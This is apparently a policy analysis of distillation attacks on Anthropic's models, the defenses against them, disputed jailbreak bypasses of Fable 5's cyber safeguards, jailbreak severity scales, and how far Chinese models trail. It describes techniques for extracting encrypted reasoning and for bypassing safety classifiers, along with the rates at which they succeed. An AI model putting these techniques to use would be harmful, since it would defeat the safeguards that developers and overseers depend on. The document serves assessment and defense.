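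An assessor can also check how many of the collected answers involve rare abilities, meaning tasks that no model already available to the distiller can do. If a distiller collects a million answers and a freely available model could have given 990,000 of them equally well, the other 10,000 deserve most of the attention. But if Anthropic is right that general reasoning improves dangerous skills, something important may have leaked even when few answers involve rare abilities.

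A third measurement compares the mistakes of the two finished models, since a student that copied the teacher may repeat its errors. Suppose both get the same 200 questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If they choose among the wrong options at random, they will agree on about 67. Agreement on 150 would be well above chance, but all models tend to pick certain wrong options, so the assessor needs to know how often unrelated models agree. If that figure is 140, then 150 is very weak evidence of copying. Similarity can also come from training on the same public texts, some of which Claude may have written. And a student that used Claude only as a grader might show no similarity.

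The most informative measurement is how much better a student model performs when trained on the restricted model's answers than when trained on the best answers available elsewhere. An assessor would train two copies of the same open model, one on each set of answers, using the same tasks and the same amount of training.

| Student (invented scores) | Score on a cyber test |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50% |
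| After training on a freely available model's answers | 62% |
| After training on the restricted model's answers | 70% |

The student gained 20 points from the restricted model's answers, but it could have gained 12 of those without the restricted model, so access to that model added 8 points. An assessor who left out the middle row would attribute all 20 points to the restricted model.

Repeating the experiment with 10,000, 100,000 and a million answers would show how the gain grows with volume and make the volume figures much more useful. A government laboratory or the developer could run these tests without knowing anything about a real campaign. The results would only approximate a foreign company's gain because, as Just Security notes, the returns probably depend on the ability in question, the student model's design and how well the company can fit the data into its own training.

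### The defenses of October 2026 and their cost

On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods, which fall into three groups, had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that this reduction was measured by the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

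The first group restricts access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's API returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's program sends it back with its next request so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Customers can't read the encrypted text, but Claude can. Distillers exploited this by changing the earlier part of the conversation, sending the encrypted reasoning back and getting Claude to print it in plain text. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot did something similar by moving the encrypted reasoning into a new conversation.

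Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the company's response, a check of the same name. The API tests whether a customer sends reasoning back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match. The check began with API accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers every account. On several models, only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it, which makes it harder for a distiller to continue from a new account after a ban.

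The second group consists of classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning, such as requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language. 许 reports that these classifiers wrongly flag less than 0.1% of innocent requests. The third group penalizes repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get tighter limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-flag rate below 0.1%. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

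People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything, though switching accounts mid-session in its coding tool makes the next reply slower. Developers have to adapt the many programs that shorten a long conversation by summarizing the early part, because this counts as editing it. They can avoid the error by dropping the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, which the customer pays for.

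At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, an agent that sends 500 requests during a long task has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500) of at least one wrongful block, if errors occur at random. The true rate is lower than 0.1%, and errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most users would see fewer wrongful blocks than this estimate implies, and a minority would see many more. Users would also pay for the blocked requests. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue, amounting to trillions of tokens, by turning distillers away.

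The true reduction may be smaller than claimed, because Anthropic can only count the distillation it recognizes. If some companies changed their methods to avoid notice or bought more transcripts from resellers, its count would miss some distillation. Distillers can also move to another company's model, as Zhipu did, and 许 reports that Anthropic warned of this. A defense at one company can therefore protect its model without slowing the foreign developer much.

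A 90% cut in exchanges may also leave a distiller with plenty of data. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. A tenth of that is about 15 million, nearly as many as all three companies in the February account made together. If, for illustration, each tenfold increase in data added four points to a student model's score, a 90% cut would lower the score by four points and a 99% cut would lower it by eight. Only an experiment with different amounts of data would show how accurate this assumption is.

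### Whether Chinese releases are slipping

If the defenses work, Chinese developers should take longer to produce their next models, and press reports in November 2026 suggested this was starting to happen. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by November 26. One source said better safeguards against distillation were "partly" responsible. Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

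The article also says Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the company said it expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it completely loses access to computing power abroad. This forecast is about chips, and the complete loss of access had not happened yet.

The evidence that distillation defenses are delaying releases is therefore one missed date, partly explained by one anonymous person. The Business Times says the details show how US companies' efforts "have slowed Chinese AI development". That may be right, but Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, in the same week. GLM-5.4 is built on an existing model about a quarter of the planned size of GLM-5.5, and Z.AI says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If so, Z.AI's release schedule has been set back more than the abilities of its models.

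Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job notices and government documents. The review found that Chinese organizations were still using the output of American models, and in increasingly sophisticated ways.

The timing gives only a weak clue about the cause of Z.AI's delay. Anthropic's stricter checks began at the end of August, and the new rule on remote access to chips took effect on November 19. The rule is unlikely to explain much of a delay to a model due in November, and the source said it could delay the launch further, from the end of the year into 2027. But Z.AI already had few options for chips. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. GLM-5.5 also has roughly 3 trillion parameters, and training runs that large can overrun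 for ordinary technical reasons.

The two causes are also hard to separate because each makes the other worse. A company that loses access to Claude's answers needs chips to produce more of its own training data, and a company that loses chips has more reason to rely on another model's answers. Some invented release times show how this affects the calculation.

| Time to the next model | With overseas chips | Without overseas chips |
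|---|---|---|
| With Claude's answers | 6 months | 9 months |
| Without Claude's answers | 8 months | 13 months |

Losing Claude's answers delays the company by two months if it keeps its chips. Losing only the chips delays it by three months, and losing both delays it by seven, two more than the separate delays combined. Losing the answers therefore adds four months if the chips are already gone. An official would be wrong to credit the whole seven-month delay to chip controls, as would a developer who credited it all to its own defenses.

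Better evidence would come from companies that lose access to either American models' answers or chips, but not both. If Anthropic and its American competitors shut out a Chinese developer that still has plenty of chips, and its releases are delayed anyway, the defenses probably caused much of the delay. If a developer that never relied on American models' answers is delayed just as much after November 19, the chips are the more likely cause. Release dates alone would not be enough, because a company can stay on schedule by releasing a weaker model.

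## Whether users can get past the safeguards

Limits on bulk copying do little to stop someone who wants a single dangerous answer. Because Fable 5 was on sale worldwide, stopping such users depended on its safeguards. In June, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how well those safeguards worked.

### How the classifiers draw a line

Cybersecurity is hard to police because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A bank's engineer and a thief both look for flaws in the bank's software, the engineer to fix them and the thief to exploit them. Work that is useful for both attack and defense is called "dual use." In early July, Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers use to sort requests.

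| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block everything, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Block a large share |
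| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated systems, according to SC Media. Such a classifier typically estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the provider blocks requests that score above a cutoff it chooses. The figures below are invented.

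| Cutoff | Harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 200 |
| 20% | 96 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 99 | 5,000 |

Lowering the cutoff from 50% to 5% stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 4,800 more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin", and says this margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company knew the false alarms would annoy users, but accepted them so that it could offer the rest of the model's abilities widely.

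The boundary between the two dual-use categories is hard to apply because a classifier often has to allow or block a search for flaws before anyone knows which flaws are there or whether another model could have found them. The boundary also moves every time a competitor releases a better model. A wide margin covers some of this uncertainty, and Anthropic has other safeguards behind it, including the model's trained refusals and later monitoring. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can investigate bypasses, a policy it says has hurt its relations with customers.

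### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

A bypass is a way of prompting that makes the classifiers underestimate how likely a request is to be harmful. Suppose requests are blocked when that estimate is above 5%, and a bypass lowers every estimate by ten percentage points. A routine request that would have scored 12% now scores 2% and gets through, while a request for ransomware falls from 95% to 85% and stays blocked. Anthropic calls this a minor bypass because it lets through only requests in the safety margin, not the harmful ones the margin is meant to keep blocked. The margin would not stop a bypass that lowered the ransomware request's score below 5%.

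A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one dangerous behavior, such as writing exploits for one type of flaw. Anthropic rates most of these as low to moderate severity because the attacker gets help with only one part of the job. That rating is reasonable when the attacker is a beginner who needs help with all of it. But a military intelligence service, the kind of user Lutnick named, may already be able to do everything except the part the bypass unlocks.

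A universal bypass gives users access to a whole class of harmful behaviors. Anthropic said in June that nobody had found one for Fable 5, though it expected that someone eventually would.

### What the Amazon researchers found

According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so its report is hard to dismiss as an attack by a rival. Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government.

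The administration said the release had a serious flaw that Anthropic would not address. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's claim that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, the workaround would be a universal bypass, at least for cybersecurity. David Sacks said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as Rozenshtein quotes him, and that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer model on sale over safety.

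Officials also complained that Anthropic brushed off their first concerns and told them on June 12 that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. They felt that Anthropic could have avoided export controls by engaging more seriously. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear beforehand that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

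Anthropic described a narrow bypass that gave access to routine defensive work. In its June 12 statement, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order. It said the flaws in the demonstration were already known. It also argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses, so recalling models on this basis would stop essentially all new releases by the leading developers.

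A source close to the company also disputed the officials' version of the calls, saying that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. These accounts may be partly compatible, since a company that offers a repair but won't withdraw its product within 90 minutes can think it is cooperating while the government finds it stubborn.

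Before the order, Anthropic had already sent the paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and created Microsoft's program for paying outsiders to report flaws, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She said the researchers had worked partly with open-source code whose flaws were publicly catalogued. That supports Anthropic's description of the flaws, but a test on known flaws does not show how much the same bypass would help someone looking for unknown ones.

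### The security executives' letter

Moussouris also signed *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized that weekend. The signatories asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the controls and commit to "an open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. iTnews initially counted 42 signatories, from companies including Adobe, Nvidia, Sophos and Zoom, and the total later passed 100.

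The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reports. They also argued that the bypass had enabled only defensive work, which the government should not treat as an offensive ability, and that blocking the models took a useful tool away from defenders.

The signatories know far more than most people about how attackers and defenders work. But if Moussouris was right about being the only outside reader of the Amazon paper, the others were relying on descriptions of it. Their letter is therefore good evidence about how useful such models are in general, but weaker evidence about this bypass. Many of them also worked for companies that could use the models.

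Senator Mark Warner questioned the administration's motives. CyberScoop quotes him as saying that the administration had repeatedly been willing to weaken other export controls and had been open about its hostility to Anthropic. His criticism is a reason to ask for the government's evidence, but it doesn't show that the bypass was harmless.

Based on the public evidence, the bypass looks narrow. Nobody has published an example of the full cyber abilities it supposedly unlocked, and the one known outside reader agreed with Anthropic. However, Anthropic chose that reader, and the government may have unpublished results from the five other companies. Two weeks into the block, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, still described the severity as contested.

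Anthropic's account also does not quite fit its own categories. It describes the finding as a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. But the model wrote code demonstrating an exploit, and Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 should always block. Anthropic responds that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the output gave an attacker very little, but the safeguards still let through something they seem designed to stop.

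### The new classifier and its cost

During the block, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. That makes the fix hard to judge, because a classifier can stop more attacks by blocking more harmless requests.

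Independent testers increasingly measure both how often models answer harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. On December 1, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched an index that rates models on both (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index also tests whether refusals hold up against common ways of getting past them.

In its system card for Fable 5.1, a later model, Anthropic says that the safeguards aim to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, but that the model is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Some of what required a bypass in June therefore seems to be allowed in Fable 5.1.

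Anthropic attributes the strongest endorsement of the repair to CAISI, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. It says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI itself does not appear to have published a statement. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) presents the phrase as the result of independent testing, but the wording comes from Anthropic's announcement, so the two should not count as separate confirmations.

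Anthropic's sentence implies that CAISI's praise covered the old safeguards too. If it did, the praise is awkward for Commerce, which had blocked Fable 5 while those safeguards were in place. But CAISI could have thought the safeguards strong and still not strong enough for a model this capable. To judge whether they were strong enough, an outsider would need to know how long CAISI's researchers tried to get past them, which harmful tasks they attempted and which attempts succeeded.

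### What 99% says about other techniques

Even with a known technique, repeated attempts raise the chance of success, as they do with identity checks. If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a provider can suspend an account that keeps triggering its classifiers and because an attempt is often more likely to fail if the previous one did.

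The 99% figure is almost no guide to how well the safeguards stop unknown techniques. Anthropic trained the classifier against this technique, so a high score shows that the training worked. A better test uses techniques that the developer has never seen. But even if testers kept 20 such techniques secret and the safeguards stopped them all, the testers could not confidently rule out that about 14% of such techniques work, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance that all 20 failed. Attackers also look for a technique that works and keep using it, rather than picking techniques at random.

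Safeguards that have held up under testing can also fail quickly when someone develops a better way to find bypasses. CNAS recounts that in January 2026, Anthropic reported a defense that had gone through over 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts without anyone finding a universal bypass. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, developed a stronger method of finding bypasses. In April, AISI took six hours to find a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI and AISI had earlier found universal bypasses in Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic used those findings to improve the safeguards.

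CNAS also reports that, according to Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, AISI developed a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal bypass. Both can be true if AISI's technique worked only on a limited range of requests, but CNAS does not give its range. For an assessment, this result may matter more than Amazon's, because AISI is a specialist government tester and its bypass worked on the long tasks that a real attack would probably involve.

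The cost of finding a working bypass is more informative than a block rate on one technique. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, estimated this cost for four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 29, 2026) reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. This is good independent support for Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was unusually well protected by the end of July. It is less reassuring about an intelligence service, which could spend far more than a nonprofit.

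Another useful measure is the chance of success per attempt across many techniques. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which draws its attacks from public competitions, found that for requests about chemical weapons this chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. These figures do not carry over to cybersecurity, where harmful requests are harder to tell from harmless ones.

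### Four criteria for severity

After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has five levels, from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times more serious than the one below. Four criteria determine the level:

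- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores to get a level. Reviewers can then raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but cannot lower it.

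Capability gain depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass would have been severe if it had let a model discover the flaw before anyone else could. The same bypass today would score zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Suppose a bypass gets a model to write working exploits for one family of website flaws. On a scale invented for this example, each criterion is scored from 0 to 4, and a total of 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 8 medium, 9 to 12 high and 13 to 16 critical.

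| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | It saves an expert several days, but existing tools do part of the job |
| Breadth | 1 | It works on one family of flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | It usually works by the third try |
| Discoverability | 1 | One research team knows it and has reported it in confidence |
| **Total** | **7** | **Medium** |

If someone posts the technique online, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 10, which is high. If a free model can then write the same exploits, capability gain falls to zero and the finding drops to CJS-0, however many people know the technique.

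The zero rule makes sense, but it makes the rating depend heavily on one judgment. Suppose the technique is public and two assessors disagree only about whether the capability gain is 0 or 1. One rates the bypass as no risk, and the other gets a total of 9, which is high. The June dispute was largely of this kind. The Amazon finding would score zero for capability gain on Anthropic's account and near the top on the administration's. With the scale, both sides would have known what to test, but they would still have had to agree on the test and on who should run it.

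CNAS proposed its own four criteria on June 26, four days before Anthropic announced its proposal. Three are similar to Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the bypass works on, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, depth, is whether the bypass works only for a single exchange or also through a long conversation or an agent's extended task. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for depth, although a bypass that fails after one answer is much less useful for breaking into a network.

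CNAS would also give the government a larger role. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported bypass, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk. Anthropic proposed to handle the response itself, using its scale to decide how quickly to act and taking immediate countermeasures for the most severe class.

### What became of the proposal

Anthropic published its draft scale within days of restoring Fable 5 and opened a channel for researchers to report cyber bypasses. Security specialists quickly compared the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies use to rate ordinary software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* called Anthropic's announcement likely one of the more consequential AI safety posts of the year.

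Developers were still far from using an agreed severity scale in August, when Gleave proposed reforms to reporting in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. He writes that developers listen to reports from FAR.AI, which he leads, but dispute how severe the bypasses are, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting bypasses. A shared scale could reduce disputes about severity, but a developer could still leave a bypass rated as severe open unless it had also agreed to a deadline.

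In November, after Anthropic and its partners had drafted a system for rating jailbreaks, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposed its own. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes the Forum's system as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. It is still a proposal, and there is no public sign that Commerce has agreed to use either the Forum's system or Anthropic's draft when deciding whether to block a model.

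## What foreign actors could do without the model

Capability gain, the first criterion in Anthropic's draft scale, applies to every kind of leak, not only bypasses. Access to a model matters only for what it adds to the abilities already within a foreign actor's reach. Suppose, for illustration, that a restricted model can do 70 hacking tasks and a model anyone can download can do 55 of them. Access to the restricted model adds 15 tasks. If a new downloadable model can do 66 of the 70 six months later, the same access adds only four. The gain usually shrinks like this because rival models keep improving while the restricted model stays the same.

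What foreign actors could do without the model depends on who they are. An intelligence service already employs people who write exploits, so a model may save it time without giving it any new capability. A beginner who lacks that expertise gains more from the model.

Safeguards also affect the comparison, since a weaker model that never refuses can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model that Zhipu released in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. But Zhipu itself acknowledged that it can't control how people change or use the model once the weights are public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model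 is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Anthropic's comparison

During the June block, Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report. Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The weakest was probably Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that had been on sale for eight months.

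Kimi K2.7 matters most for an export control, because a Chinese intelligence service could use it regardless of what Washington ordered. But it was very new, as the research group Epoch AI lists Kimi K2.7 Code as released on June 12, the day of Lutnick's letter.

If the comparison is right, the reported bypass gave foreign attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and its post omits the number of attempts and whether the models had to search a whole program or only the flawed part. A model that finds a flaw every time is far more useful than one that finds it once in 50 attempts, though both "could" find it. That difference matters less here because the flaws were reportedly already known.

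The comparison doesn't show what Mythos 5 could do without safeguards, because a test that every model passes can't identify the most capable one. Anthropic writes in the same post that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

Harder tests do separate the models. In July, a joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested whether Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, could turn known software flaws into working exploits. It used 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The most capable US models, with their safeguards off, managed to run code of their own choice in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. With credit for partial progress, the US models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,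 study shows* (Shen, 2026). The evaluators didn't name the US models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5 was among them.

A bypass that unlocked everything in Fable 5 could therefore have given a foreign attacker something no Chinese model offered that summer, even if the reported bypass did not.

However, another American model might have offered much of it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) describes AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic gave to selected defenders in April. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three of ten, too few runs to tell the two apart. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks. The June order did not cover GPT-5.5, and AISI had found a universal bypass for its safeguards in six hours. Unless OpenAI had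 fixed that bypass, a skilled attacker might have had a near substitute for Mythos 5 throughout the block.

### How far behind the followers are

Most published measurements compare the best American models with either Chinese models or open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The two comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests each model on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. It then looks for an older closed model with similar results and counts the months between the two release dates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also identifies the older US models that performed about as well as GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses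 a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cyber ability.

Epoch AI's main index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability. Epoch AI used it to compare open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026. Epoch AI had earlier compared Chinese and American models, using data up to about December 2025. CAISI has its own measure of general ability, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one result.

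| Measured by | Follower | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| Digital Watch, citing CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | 8 |
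| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, early 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model since 2023 | General | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |

The results agree fairly well, considering how differently the testers worked. Some of the variation comes from how catching up is defined. Epoch AI puts the lag for open-weight models at four months if the follower only has to score close enough to the older model that the difference could be chance, and at six months if it has to score higher.

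The gap AISI reports has also narrowed. It was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The trailing models are also cheaper to use. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with the Claude models that GLM-5.2 roughly matched, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

All these figures measure past performance, and an assessor should not read them as forecasts. GLM-5.2 matched a February model on the short tasks, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps. If those jumps were unusually hard to copy, matching them would take longer than four months.

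The evidence on GLM-5.3 is mixed. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that malicious actors had access to models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's, citing GLM-5.3 as their example. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, counted back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, would put it level with the frontier models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both claims can be right if GLM-5.3 builds complete exploits as Mythos Preview does, but less reliably.

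At the other extreme, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the US-China performance gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). In March, Anthropic's top model led by 2.7%. For exploits, the V8 results from July suggest that restricting an American model achieves much more than an official would infer from such a small lead. The percentage also doesn't measure the lead in months, which depends on how fast scores rise.

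### From a gap to a lead time

Lead time is how long foreign actors would need to reach an equal ability without access to the model. No agency has published a way to calculate it, but a simple illustration is

**lead time in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points the follower gains in a year**

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the follower keeps that pace, a 7-point gap equals a lag of six months (12 × 7 ÷ 14). The table applies this formula to Fable 5, which scored 162.5.

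| Follower | Score | Gap | Lead time at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max, the best Chinese model on June 9 | 153.6 | 8.9 | 7.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model on June 9 | 151.0 | 11.5 | 9.8 months |
| Kimi K3, released on July 16 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 months |

On June 9, the estimate from the first row would have been that a Chinese model would match Fable 5 in late January 2027. Kimi K3 came out five weeks later, and its score moved the estimate to late November 2026. Companies release models every few months, so a follower's best score stays flat for a while and then jumps, and one release can change the estimate by months.

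The same problem affects estimates of how far behind a model already is. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to deal with it. Qwen3.7-Max came out on May 19 with a score of 153.6. The nearest leading model below that score was Gemini 3 Pro, released six months earlier, and the nearest above it was GPT-5.2 Pro, released just over five months earlier. A line fitted through all the leading models reaches that score in early November 2025, about six and a half months before Qwen3.7-Max came out. scaling01 favors the fitted line, which depends less on any single release date.

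The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and from 151.9 to 155.6 for Qwen3.7-Max. If the true scores were at opposite ends of these intervals, the lead time could be anywhere from three to twelve months. An error that large is unlikely, but quoting 7.7 months without a range would be misleading.

Chinese models' rate of improvement is harder to establish than the leader's because it depends on which model the measurement starts from. The best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K3, but by almost 16 points a year if the measurement starts with DeepSeek-V3, less than a month earlier. The June gap of 8.9 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate and seven at the faster one.

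The formula doesn't include the leader's later progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, more than the earlier trend would have predicted. That widens the gap between Chinese models and the newest American model but doesn't delay the day when a Chinese model equals Fable 5. An official deciding about one model needs an estimate of when a Chinese model will equal it.

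Results that AISI reported in December 2026 provide a partial check on the June estimate. Six months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot, matched it on AISI's new simulated networks, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither got through the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already beaten. Kimi never refused, and a successful attack cost about $42.

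A June estimate of seven to nine months would therefore have been somewhat too long for this kind of hacking. Each model had ten attempts, which may be too few to show a real difference between the two, and the networks had no human defenders. Even so, by December an attacker no longer needed Mythos 5 to do what these tests measured.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The most serious weakness is using one index for every ability. Kimi K3 was 5 points behind Fable 5 on the ECI, which suggests a lead of about four months. But in the same month it produced no complete exploits for V8, while the best US models produced them for half the flaws. A different cyber test made the gap look smaller. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long hacking scenarios that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved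 some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now done so too. Irregular still found the best closed models clearly better at sustaining long operations and recovering from setbacks.

An assessor should therefore calculate lead time separately for each dangerous ability. If a follower needs three months to match a model's coding and twelve to match its exploits, restricting the model for its exploits protects a twelve-month lead, which the average of seven and a half months would understate.

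The measurements also cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the gap may be too small. Leading American companies don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. How much each reason matters depends on the decision. For example, an unreleased American model widens the overall American lead but doesn't change how long rivals need to match Fable 5.

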